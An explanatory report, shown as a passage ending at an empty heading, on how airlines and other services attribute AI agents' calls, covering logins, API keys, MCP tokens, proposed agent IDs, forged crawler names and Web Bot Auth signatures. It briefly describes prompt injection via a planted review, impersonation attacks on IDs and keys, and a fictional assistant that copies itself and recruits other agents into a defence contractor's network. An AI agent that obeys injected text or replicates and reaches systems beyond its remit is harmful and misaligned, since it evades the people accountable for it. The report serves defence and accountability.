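# Tracing AI Agents' Calls to Outside Services Back to Their Users and Developers

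## What a service can see when an AI agent calls it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools outside itself. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which repeatedly reads the state of the task, chooses an action and reads the result. People use agents to search the web, compare prices, write software and buy things. An agent makes a tool call whenever it uses something outside itself, for example to load a page, query a database or pay a bill. The service is the website or other software that receives the call, together with the organisation that runs it.

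Services have always had to decide whom to answer and whom to hold responsible. When a human customer used a web page, a service could usually rely on an account, a payment card and the assumption that the person typing was the one who wanted the result. That assumption is less reliable when an agent makes the call, because several parties can be involved and the service may have dealt with only one of them, or none.

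### The parties behind one call

Suppose Ruth asks an AI travel assistant to book her father a flight from Lisbon to Oslo. Ruth is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The software company that wrote the assistant is its developer. The travel agency that runs it for customers and holds the accounts it uses is the deployer. The assistant's language model runs on the machines of another company, the model provider, which logs the calls it handles. The airline is the service. Ruth's father is the data subject, the person whom the data is about. The airline will need his name and date of birth, and he may not know that any software is involved.

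One party often fills several of these roles. Someone who writes an agent at home and runs it on a downloaded model is principal, developer, deployer and model provider at once. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses similar vocabulary, with "user" for principal, and gives a flight-booking website as its example of a service. It also points out that the deployer can generally see everything the agent puts out, while the service sees only what reaches it. The airline gets a booking request, but it doesn't see Ruth's instruction or that the agent looked at three other airlines.

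What else it gets depends on the route by which the agent arrives.

### In a browser, logged in as Ruth

The simplest arrangement needs no cooperation from the airline. The agent opens the ordinary website in a browser, logged in to Ruth's account, and fills in the form as Ruth would. (It needs her credentials to do so, one of the dangers United Airlines cited in November 2026 when it banned outside agents from booking, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.)

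Each request comes from an IP address, the number to which the airline's server sends its reply. If the browser runs on Ruth's laptop, the address belongs to her home connection. If the agency runs the browser in a data centre, the address belongs to the data centre, and the agency's other customers may share it. Each request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text giving the browser's name and version. ("User agent" is web engineers' jargon for a browser and is much older than AI agents.) The sender can put anything in this line. Finally, the browser shows that it is logged in by sending a small piece of data that the site gave it when Ruth signed in, and the airline uses this data to identify her account.

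A determined service can collect more. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website whose server logged the time, the settings of the encrypted connection and the HTTP headers (the labelled lines that come before the content of a web request). A script in the pages recorded clicks, key presses and mouse movements. They sent six agents to the site, thirty times each, with the same instructions. The user-agent strings of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and the open-source Browser Use mostly gave "headless Chrome", meaning Chrome running without a window, which is a fair sign of automation. AutoGen's mostly gave Microsoft Edge and Skyvern's mostly gave plain Chrome, as a person's might. The behaviour of these two agents was more revealing, because they submitted text in a form with almost no key presses, which people can do only by pasting.

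A simple classifier using all these signals distinguished the six agents from one another, from human visitors and from older web crawlers with 100 percent accuracy. However, that result comes from one site and one set of instructions, and the classifier needed data from a whole visit to achieve it. After the first three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, had only passed 60 percent. Some of the signals may also have little to do with the agent. Kang and colleagues suspect that one of the steadiest, the order in which the browser offers encryption methods, reflects the underlying hardware.

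Even a perfect classifier of this kind would tell the airline only the make of the agent. The airline still would not know that a travel agency runs this one, or that Ruth asked for anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes that a service that requires a login will by default attribute the agent's actions to the user, so the airline's records would show that Ruth booked her father's seat herself.

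### Through an API, with a key

An API, or application programming interface, lets programs use a service without clicking through web pages. The caller sends a structured request, here a flight number and a passenger's details, and gets structured data back. The airline gives each registered customer an API key, a long secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. In this case the registered customer is the travel agency.

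The airline now knows which company's account the request came from, which it could not see when the agent used Ruth's login. But it may no longer be able to identify Ruth as the user. The booking includes her father's name but not necessarily hers, and requests from all the agency's customers arrive under one key, probably from the same few servers. If one customer's agent floods the fare search with requests, the airline can write to the agency or cut off all its customers. The key also does not show whether an agent is involved, since a clerk's script could send the identical request.

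Anyone who holds an API key can also pass for its owner. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, anyone can copy an API key indefinitely, and no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* says that in a chain of several vendors, delegation may end at a key with no accountable person attached, and a legitimate agent, a stolen credential and a convincing clone can look much the same from outside. SpruceID sells identity systems, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the description fits how keys work.

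### Through a tool server, with an OAuth token

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A service sets up an MCP server that lists its tools, giving each one's name and the arguments it takes. A program called the client makes the agent's calls. When MCP's maintainers published the current version on 28 July 2026, they counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. A sample call in their release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) asks a tool named "search" for "otters" and includes the client's name, "my-app", and version, "1.0".

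That label gives the airline little reliable information. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the field is optional, the sender fills it in, and the protocol does not verify it. The maintainers intend it for display, logging and debugging, and advise against relying on it for security decisions.

The token is a different matter. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without handing over the password. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, the exchange runs as follows:

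1. The client calls the airline's tool server with no token. The server refuses, and its reply points the client to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The client gives the authorization server a client ID. In the method the protocol now favours, the ID is a web address, and the authorization server fetches a description of the client from it.
3. The client opens a browser window, in which Ruth approves the access.
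4. The browser brings a code back to the client, which trades the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request it sends from then on. The airline's server must reject any token that the authorization server issued for use somewhere else.

The token also has scopes, which limit what the client may do with it. One scope might cover reading Ruth's bookings and another changing them. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server returns an error listing what is missing, and the client can ask Ruth to grant it.

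Of the three routes, this one gives the airline the most information. It has Ruth's account, an ID for the client, and a record that she approved a certain kind of access. The airline does not learn which model is running or what Ruth asked for. It also can't tell from the token which instance of the agent (one running copy with its own user and history) is calling. Ruth might have two running, one booking for her father and one for herself, and both could send the same token. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed its session number, so a service that wants to connect one call to the next has to give the agent a reference to send back. Some clients act on their own behalf, so their tokens aren't tied to a user. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and an airline that leaves it out has only an IP address and a name that anyone could have typed.

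Turkish Airlines runs a server of this sort. Each user signs in with a frequent-flyer account, according to ZenML's *Building the First Airline MCP Server for Agent-Based Customer Interactions* (2026), a summary of a talk by the server's builders. This lets the airline limit calls by each member and so discourage competitors from scraping its seat availability, which it could not do if it had only an agency's key. The server is read-only, so the agent finds a flight and gives the traveller a pre-filled link to buy it on the website. If the agent followed the link itself, it would be back in the browser, with all the ambiguity of that route. The airline must have some way to connect the two stages, since it reported €15 million in bookings through MCP after July 2025, according to Travel Extra's *Turkish Airlines reports €15m in MCP-driven bookings as ChatGPT referral traffic booms* (2025).

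### Names, proofs, permissions and blame

This section distinguishes four terms that people often use loosely. Identification is giving a name, as the user-agent string and "my-app" do. Authentication is checking that a party is who it says it is. Authorization is permission to do a particular thing, such as the scopes on Ruth's token. Attribution is linking an observed action to the agent, developer, deployer or principal behind it. It usually becomes necessary later, when a passenger disputes a charge or somebody finds a few thousand fake reservations.

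A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. The airline's login page reliably authenticates control of an account, but automated programs can use valid credentials too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. Authorization doesn't ensure that the action is right. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth confirms that the token is valid and has the right scopes, but an attacker who plants text where the agent will read it may still induce the agent to use those permissions against the wrong target. For attribution, Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the registry that connects cars' licence plates to people. All three routes to the airline authenticate some account, but the link from that account to a particular agent is weak.

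Many proposals for strengthening it use public-key signatures. The sender creates a pair of related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a request, the sender's software uses the request and the private key to compute a string of characters called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the request since. The sender never sends the private key, which is an advantage over an API key or an ordinary OAuth token, because those work for anyone who captures them. *AI Identity* describes schemes in which each signature covers the request's address, the time and a single-use number, so that a thief cannot attach an old signature to a new request.

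A signature proves only that the signer holds a particular key. To identify the signer, someone has to keep a trustworthy list of who owns each key. An ordinary script can also sign requests, so a signature doesn't show that a language model made the call.

### The 2024 proposal

Work on tracing AI agents owes much to *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Ezell and colleagues. They assessed three ways to give governments and the public information about "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They suggested that an agent calling a service could send its identifier in a request header, and that the service could refuse requests that lacked certain guarantees. In their example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, looks up the identifier on the transactions, and asks the deployer to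 investigate or shut the agent down.

Chan and colleagues presented the measures as options that needed more study before adoption, partly because information about a person's agents can also be information about the person. Their scheme also relies on deployers, who already see the inputs and outputs of the agents they run and could attach the identifiers. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that people can run agents themselves, without a deployer, and that someone with bad intentions might do so to avoid detection.

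An identifier on each call would have to help the airline work out which agent is calling (ideally down to the running copy), who built it, who runs it, and for whom it is acting. These answers can come from different sources, and one can be missing or wrong without affecting the others. If the agent uses the agency's API key, the airline gets some evidence of who runs the agent but learns nothing about Ruth. If it uses Ruth's own login, the airline can identify her but can't see that the agency is involved.

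## What an agent's identifier should contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed design for what the airline should receive. It defines an ID as a container with two parts: an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one agent, and attributes, which are any information attached to the string. The string can be random, or it can carry a little information, such as the time the agent started. Attributes can be stored inside the ID, such as the name of the company running the agent, or behind a link, such as a database of past incidents.

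They compare this to an aircraft's tail number. The number on a particular Boeing 747 leads to that plane's maintenance and incident history, and also to facts that apply to every 747.

### Why an account or a product name is too coarse

Chan and colleagues attach the ID to an instance, which in the simplest case is a single chat session. Take Ruth's two sessions again, one booking her father's flight and the other looking for a hotel for her. The hotel session reads a review containing instructions planted by an attacker (a prompt injection) and starts sending the airline hundreds of junk fare searches. The flight session is still behaving properly. Both sessions have the same product name and account, so the airline can only block both or neither. With an identifier for each session, it could block the hotel session and keep serving the flight session.

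Another drawback of an API key is that it works at only one service. If the airline revokes it, the agent can still use other services, and an agency that receives complaints from six services can't easily tell that they concern the same agent. A system card, in which a developer describes a system's abilities and test results, covers the whole product.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a fictional example of a name failing to identify an agent. In 2030, a home assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the wifi, and these bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and several of the other agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish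 "thin" identity, which connects an agent's acts to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents into lasting actors with coherent goals of their own. They class *IDs for AI Systems* among the proposals that could provide only the thin kind. That seems right, since eighteen sessions with eighteen IDs may all be pursuing one goal, but the airline mostly needs the thin kind.

An instance is also an abstraction that doesn't always match anything in the running software. According to *AI Identity*, the most mature credentials for software identify a running process, and thousands of processes may run the same agent at once. But one process can serve many users, and one conversation can move between machines, so a credential for the process does not by itself identify Ruth's session. Memory causes another difficulty, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition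 leaves it out. If the assistant keeps notes across all of Ruth's sessions, text planted in the hotel session could reach the flight session, and separate IDs would make the sessions look more independent than they are.

### What to attach to it

Chan and colleagues sort attributes into four categories. Behaviour is what the agent has done, especially any incidents it was involved in. Properties include the contents of the system card and the results of safety tests. Context consists of any external memory the instance uses and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer writes. Relationships are the other agents that this one created or came from.

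Each of these can be more or less specific. An incident record might cover only this session, every session Ruth has started, every session whose system prompt contains harmful instructions, every incident involving both hospitals and one dated version of a model, or all versions of that model. The choice affects what the airline can infer. A clean record means almost nothing for a session that started four minutes ago, so the record of the whole product is a better guide. For an agent that has been running for months, its own record may be more useful.

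For a first trial, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: a system card, a database of incidents associated with the system, and the IDs of any agents it descends from or that descend from it. This list omits whom to contact, which is probably what the airline would want to know first. The omission matters little when one well-known company both makes and runs the system, but when a travel agency builds on another company's model, the airline needs to know about both companies. In their appendix, Chan and colleagues cover such chains by having the agency link to the model provider's ID or copy that ID's contents into its own ID.

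*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer list: the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools available to it, the scope of its permission, the period for which the record is valid, and the evidence someone would need to reconstruct its actions later. The list includes tools because an agent's possible actions depend on them as well as on its model. Two copies of Ruth's assistant pose very different risks if only one can make payments.

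### Who sees which attribute, and for how long

The airline, Ruth, and any other agent that deals with hers would receive the ID directly. Chan and colleagues call these primary parties. Secondary parties, such as auditors and regulators, get it afterwards from a primary party or from records. A thief might also get it after a data breach. Chan and colleagues also expect some recipients to pass the ID on. For instance, a bank that handles a payment for an agent should give the agent's ID to whoever receives the money.

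Chan and colleagues favor selective disclosure, meaning that not everyone can see everything in an ID. If the ID includes the user's verified identity, perhaps only government authorities should be able to read that part. The system prompt is harder, because it may contain private details about Ruth, but the airline would like to know whether somebody has planted instructions in it. One solution is for a trusted third party to read the agent's history, look for planted instructions and add a certificate to the ID if it finds none. The airline then sees the certificate but not the history. The third party still sees the whole history, which Chan and colleagues count as a privacy problem.

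Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper on infrastructure that an intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when needed, much as internet providers share customer information in response to a criminal investigation. None of these arrangements stops someone who legitimately obtained a name from passing it on.

Attributes also need a lifetime. Ruth's session may last ten minutes, but her father might dispute the charge three months later. Chan and colleagues leave the period to each field and point out that financial institutions already have to keep records for set times. In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a particular task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. How long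 an identity lasts and how long its record is kept are separate choices, so an identity that expires after ten minutes can leave a record that lasts for years.

### When a new ID is due

Software is easy to copy, pause and combine, so a deployer needs rules for deciding when one agent has become another. Chan and colleagues assume an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, such as "travel-assistant-3.2:7f41c9". Their guiding idea is that an ID should cover the history that could affect the agent's current behavior.

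A new session therefore gets a new second half. They tentatively suggest that a session Ruth closes and reloads the next day keep its old ID, because its earlier context and incidents are still relevant to what it will do. A deployer that prefers to issue a new ID should link it to the old one. It is less clear how to handle regenerated answers. If Ruth asks the assistant to redo its list of flights and then continues the conversation from both versions, the two branches share a past but no longer affect each other, so each should have its own ID with a link to the common ancestor.

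The same reasoning applies when software combines several running agents into one, for example by having Ruth's assistant and her brother's debate where the family should go. The combination gets a new ID that links to its parts, since the original agents can keep running alongside it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on extra examples, can change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it, so the first half of the identifier changes and links back to the original system. Chan and colleagues are reluctant to describe the training examples in the ID because users may expect those to stay private.

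These rules work only where the deployer can see how sessions are connected. Ruth could paste yesterday's conversation into a new session, which would then have no recorded ancestor. She could also write a program at home that sends a question to two hosted sessions and merges the answers, and neither deployer would know that a composite existed. A deployer could look for copying by comparing the inputs of all of a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such invasive monitoring for high-stakes uses.

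### Parents and children

The links matter most when an agent creates others. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a telephone scam. A user sets up an agent to defraud people, and it creates sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers, to make the calls. The telephone company requires each sub-agent's ID, which includes the deployer's name and a link to the parent, and stores it with the call record. When some victims complain, the company notifies the police, who take the matching call records to the deployers and, if necessary, get a warrant for the deployers' logs. The links all lead back to one parent agent, and so to the user who set it up.

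Without the links, the police might see a dozen small cases at several companies. But they could also ask internet providers to trace the callers' IP addresses, if the telephone company had recorded them, so Chan and colleagues conclude conservatively that IDs would save time but not make anything newly possible. The scammer could avoid IDs by running the sub-agents privately or choosing deployers that issue none, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone service could refuse to connect an agent without an ID.

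That would guarantee an ID but not an accurate link to the parent. When the parent and child run at different companies, the child's deployer has to find out who the parent is, and the parent is the one party with a reason to lie. It could leave the field blank or name somebody else's agent, so a useful link needs some proof from the parent's deployer. The 2024 design does not specify how that would work.

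### Three ways an ID can fail verification

The airline can rely on an ID only if the ID is the one its author created, the named author really created it, it belongs to the agent that is now calling, and the author is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues derive three kinds of attack from the first three conditions.

In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the airline, perhaps by deleting an incident from it. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a false ID and claims it came from the travel agency. In instance spoofing, the attacker takes an ID that the agency issued and uses it for a different agent.

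Ordinary encrypted web connections already protect data from tampering in transit. If the agency digitally signs its IDs, services can detect forged ones. Instance spoofing is harder to stop, because a signed ID is just text and remains valid when copied. After receiving Ruth's ID, the airline could present it to a hotel. Chan and colleagues propose binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, so that a copy of the ID alone is useless.

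They don't analyze whether the author is trustworthy or whether the attributes are accurate. Both are large omissions, since an ID can pass every check and still contain a false statement. *AI Identity* gives the example of agent cards, descriptions that agents publish for other agents to read. The publisher can sign a card, but no third party confirms what it says about the agent's model or behaviour.

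### What later proposals add

By 2026 the idea had reached standards bodies and international panels. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) included "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a July report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that have a limited scope, that expire, and that agents cannot pass to one another on their own initiative. These should let the other party check whom it is dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions.

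The Consensus is vaguer than the 2024 paper about what the identifier refers to. It allows attribution to "the relevant agent or deployment" and gives no rules for branches or regenerated answers. It is more specific about who does the work. It says model developers should supply verifiable facts about the model and announce material changes to it, and agent developers should build the systems that issue credentials. It also says deployers should renew the credentials when the agent or its model changes, and cloud platforms should make credentials work only inside the environment for which they were issued. The companion reports that systems now create, clone and destroy sub-agents so quickly that long-lived credentials are impractical for the sub-agents.

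It also describes national projects. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. A Chinese standards committee is drafting codes for agent packages and instances, which resemble the two halves of Chan and colleagues' identifier. In the United States, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presented ten tenets for NIST in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as having its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

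*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines which attributes can single out an agent in a given setting, such as a trading platform. An attribute is an identifier if every agent in that setting has a value for it and no two agents have the same value. It is a partial identifier if at least two agents share a value.

Their main example of a partial identifier is the model hash, a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Agents that run the same release have the same hash. The hash can therefore show which release an agent runs, which is useful if that release turns out to be faulty, but it can't show which agent made a booking. The same is true of the version number, and usually of the owner's name.

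The model also defines selective disclosure precisely. Everything that a setting records about an agent is its partial identity. What the agent shows to a particular party is its profile, which consists of the identifier plus a chosen set of partial identifiers. An auditor who needs to know only that the agent exists and who owns it would see two fields. Because every profile includes the identifier, two services that share their records can match them, however little each service saw.

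Ramil and colleagues' model does not fit Ruth's case exactly, because it has fields for an owner who answers for the agent and delegates authority to it, but none for a separate deployer. When an agency runs the assistant and a customer instructs it, the ID needs to identify both.

### Ruth's booking, field by field

The table applies these ideas to the flight to Oslo. Chan and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe who should see what, so the last three columns show one reasonable way to divide access. "Investigator" means a police force or regulator with a case to pursue.

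| Party | Field | Example | Airline | Investigator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier | travel-assistant-3.2:7f41c9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent | Start and expiry | 14:02 to 15:02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent | Model, version, system card | Link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Tools | Fare search, booking, payment | Yes | Yes | For the product |
| Agent | Incidents | None for this session, four for the product | Yes | Yes | For the product |
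| Agent | System prompt and memory | Includes the father's date of birth | Only the result of a check for planted instructions | With legal authority | No |
| Agent | Parent and children | Parent is Ruth's trip-planning session | Parent's identifier | Whole chain | No |
| Developer | Name and contact | The software company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer | Name and urgent contact | The travel agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
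| Principal | Customer reference | A number that only the agency can interpret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Principal | Verified name | Ruth | No | With legal authority | No |
| Principal | Permission given | One return ticket, up to €400 | Yes | Yes | No |

The customer reference lets the airline limit or report one customer of the agency without learning who she is, though the airline may still get Ruth's name from the payment if she uses her own card. The public column contains only facts about products and companies. Ruth's father, whose passport details the agent is handling, could look up the agency and its assistant there, but he would find no sign that an agent had used his data.

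### Out of date, ignored or lent

The attributes in an identifier become outdated. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card from the original launch. A certificate about how an agent will behave also becomes less reliable the longer the agent runs. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits, while the Singapore Consensus proposes that deployers renew credentials whenever the model changes. *AgentDID* (2026) instead separates stable facts, such as the underlying model, from conditions that can change by the minute. Issuers certify the stable facts in advance. To check the changing conditions, the other party sends a challenge during the interaction, and the agent has to prove that it meets them at that moment.

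Neither renewal nor a live challenge will necessarily catch a deployer that swaps the model without saying so. The airline cannot recompute the model hash, because the weights are private. Ramil and colleagues propose monitoring the agent's behaviour instead. In their worked example, an agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the monitor raises an alert if a new reading differs from the average by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 would trigger an alert, but they acknowledge that a swap that raised the time to 230 would go unnoticed. A harmless network delay could also set off a false alarm.

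Recipients may also ignore the attributes, as people often ignore warnings on the web. Software could check the attributes instead, and Chan and colleagues give the example of browsers that refuse to open sites with invalid certificates. Agent IDs would be harder to check, because a browser tests whether a certificate is valid, whereas nobody has settled which facts about an agent would justify turning it away. Badges can also mislead people. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

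This objection applies much more to the attributes than to the identifier. An airline that never opens the system card will still have the identifier in its records when a complaint arrives, and can then use it to ask the agency about that session.

Lending is a harder problem because the rightful holder cooperates. Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of passing for a registered agent, but the proof assumes that the attacker lacks the agent's private key, which a lender can hand over. Credentials that work only in one computing environment would prevent that, but the lender could still have the genuine agent buy something and pass it on. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. They expect some people to refuse, since a borrower's misconduct would stay on the ID's record, but this will not deter anyone who can get a new ID for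 free.

The worst outcome is that an investigator trusts the ID and accuses the wrong person. If someone borrowed or stole Ruth's ID and made a few hundred fake reservations with it, the airline's records would point to her, and she might not have the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive or as the only evidence. In Ruth's case, an investigator could also check the agency's log, which should show whether session 7f41c9 sent those requests.

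## Signing requests to prove which agent sent them

An ID is useful to the airline only if the airline can tell that the travel agency sent it. The usual evidence is still the user-agent string, which the sender can set to anything, and the IP address. AI companies support both checks by publishing the strings and addresses their software uses.

### How often senders forge a name

Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet scanning, recorded requests from 824 addresses impersonating six AI crawlers that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. (A crawler is a program that collects web pages in bulk.) The same addresses sent requests under all six names, in almost equal numbers. They asked for files in which careless administrators leave passwords and cloud keys. Their user-agent string for Anthropic's ClaudeBot matched the real one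 exactly, so no rule based on the string could have told them apart. Checking the four companies' address lists could have, because none of the 824 addresses was on any of them.

Sometimes the name alone shows that a request is forged. Website owners put the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to opt out of AI training. No Google crawler sends it as a user-agent string, so all 263,849 sessions that GreyNoise recorded under that name had a forged user agent.

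DataDome, which sells bot detection, sent requests to 698,214 websites with a forged ChatGPT-User string, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone chatting with ChatGPT. Of these sites, 79.7 percent let the request through and 17.8 percent stopped it. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* concludes that nearly 80 percent of sites can't tell a real agent from an impostor, but the test doesn't establish that, because many sites admit everyone and would have let the request through under any name. Sending a second request with an invented name would have shown how many sites the forgery fooled.

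Estimates of how much traffic is forged vary widely. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot detection, examined two weeks of requests to its customers' sites in July 2025. Its report, *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), classes 5.7 percent of requests under 16 AI crawler names as forged, and 16.5 percent of those under ChatGPT-User. In February 2026, DataDome counted 7.9 million forged ChatGPT-User requests on its own network, but the highest rate it found for any name was about 2.4 percent, for PerplexityBot. Rates were far higher on a new, unpromoted website owned by Duane Forrester, who described two weeks of its logs in Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*. Of 33 requests in the names of AI assistants, 27 failed the address check, as did 692 of 799 in the name of Googlebot, Google's search crawler. Forrester warns readers to treat the numbers with caution,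 and a site with almost no genuine visitors will mostly attract scanners.

The independent figures are lower. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an academic study, found that 33 of 9,103 requests naming Googlebot were suspicious, as were 381 of 15,132 naming Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers suspect that their institution's filters had already removed many forgeries. Their test was also lenient, because it flagged a request only if it came from outside the network that sent at least 90 percent of that bot's traffic. HUMAN Security found that nearly all the forged ChatGPT-User requests came from the same network as the genuine ones, Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent a server. The academic test would have missed those forgeries. Forgery is clearly routine, but nobody has a reliable rate for the web as a whole.

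### Why address lists are not enough

Checking the exact address against the operator's list is much better than trusting the name given in the request. But some forgers rent addresses close to the real ones, hoping sites will check only roughly. HUMAN Security recorded more than 14,000 requests from one address just outside a range OpenAI had published.

A failed check doesn't prove forgery, because the company's list of addresses may be incomplete. Perplexity's crawler failed 24 of 36 checks on Forrester's site, but Perplexity has a record of fetching pages from addresses it doesn't list, so some of the 24 requests may have been genuine.

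The airline's larger problem is that many agents give no name to check. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many browsing agents use a browser built on the same code as Chrome, so their user-agent strings look like anyone else's. An agent running on Ruth's laptop also uses her home IP address, which no company would put on a list. Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's bot detection against seven agents, and it detected one.

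In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test websites in January and February 2026. Even some cloud agents appeared to be running in homes, because they route their traffic through household connections in the United States. The cloud version of Browser Use arrived from 35 different networks and Skyvern from 34. ChatGPT Agent was the exception. It came from a data centre and was identifiable by two extra headers, which carried a signature and the web address of the signer.

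### How Web Bot Auth works

Those headers belong to Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which automated clients sign their web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), dated 1 September, is the current text. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the document, but according to its status page it has not yet gone to the IETF's steering group. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024.

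Meunier and Major want an agent to be able to prove its identity to a website with which it has had no previous contact. That rules out API keys, since an agent that visits the whole web can't agree on a secret with every site. It also makes dedicated IP addresses unattractive, because buying them takes money and specialist knowledge, and rented cloud addresses may have had other users. With signatures, a call from Ruth's assistant would go as follows:

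1. In advance, the travel agency creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file, called a directory, at a fixed path on its own web domain.
2. When the assistant calls the airline, its software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key. It adds the signature and the URL where the agency publishes its keys.
3. The airline's server reads the URL. If it doesn't already hold the agency's keys, it fetches them over an encrypted connection.
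4. The server picks out the key that the request refers to and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the server logs the URL from which it got the key. The airline can then limit, admit or block that URL, as it would an IP address.

The request might look like this, with the long strings shortened and one header split over several lines:

```
GET /fares?from=LIS&to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
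Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel-agency.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796133720;
                 expires=1796137320;
                 keyid="Xq3v...9fA";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:bT8wK...Zg==:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for fares from Lisbon to Oslo. Signature-Agent gives the agency's URL. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" ties the three new headers together. The brackets in Signature-Input list what the signature covers: the method (GET), the authority (the airline's domain name), the path (/fares), and the Signature-Agent entry. Covering that entry stops anyone from replacing the agency's URL with another.

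The remaining fields describe the signature:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| created | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 14:02 UTC on 1 December 2026. |
| expires | When the signature stops being valid, here an hour later. |
| keyid | A short fingerprint computed from the public key, which tells the airline's server which key to use. |
| tag | Always "web-bot-auth", so that the server can disregard signatures made for other purposes. |

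Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours. The software engineer Simon Willison published the headers of a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent made in August 2025, and its signature was valid for exactly one hour. The same request carried an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. An agent may need that string for pages to display properly, which is one reason to identify the agent outside the user-agent string.

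### Why the URL matters more than the key

The agency should change its keys from time to time. It publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new one, and later removes the old one. The keyid changes because it is computed from the key, but the URL stays the same, so the airline still recognises the agency.

The airline's server has to store each key together with the URL it came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at cheap-fares.example and sends the airline a properly signed request, so the server fetches and stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names travel-agency.example in the Signature-Agent header. A server that looks up keys by keyid alone will find the attacker's key, verify the signature, and log the request as the agency's. The agency couldn't detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the airline's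 server would never fetch the agency's directory. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the URL and the key as a pair.

An agent can also name a key file elsewhere on a site instead of the standard directory, but that identifies the signer less firmly because the encrypted connection confirms only the host and doesn't show who controls a particular page on it. If the agency let customers put their own pages on its site, one of them could upload a key file there. The standard directory has a fixed path reserved for whoever runs the domain.

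Fetching keys also carries some risk for the airline, because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the airline's own network, or of a file large enough to tie up the server. Meunier and Major advise limiting the file size, the waiting time and the addresses that the server will contact.

### What a valid signature proves

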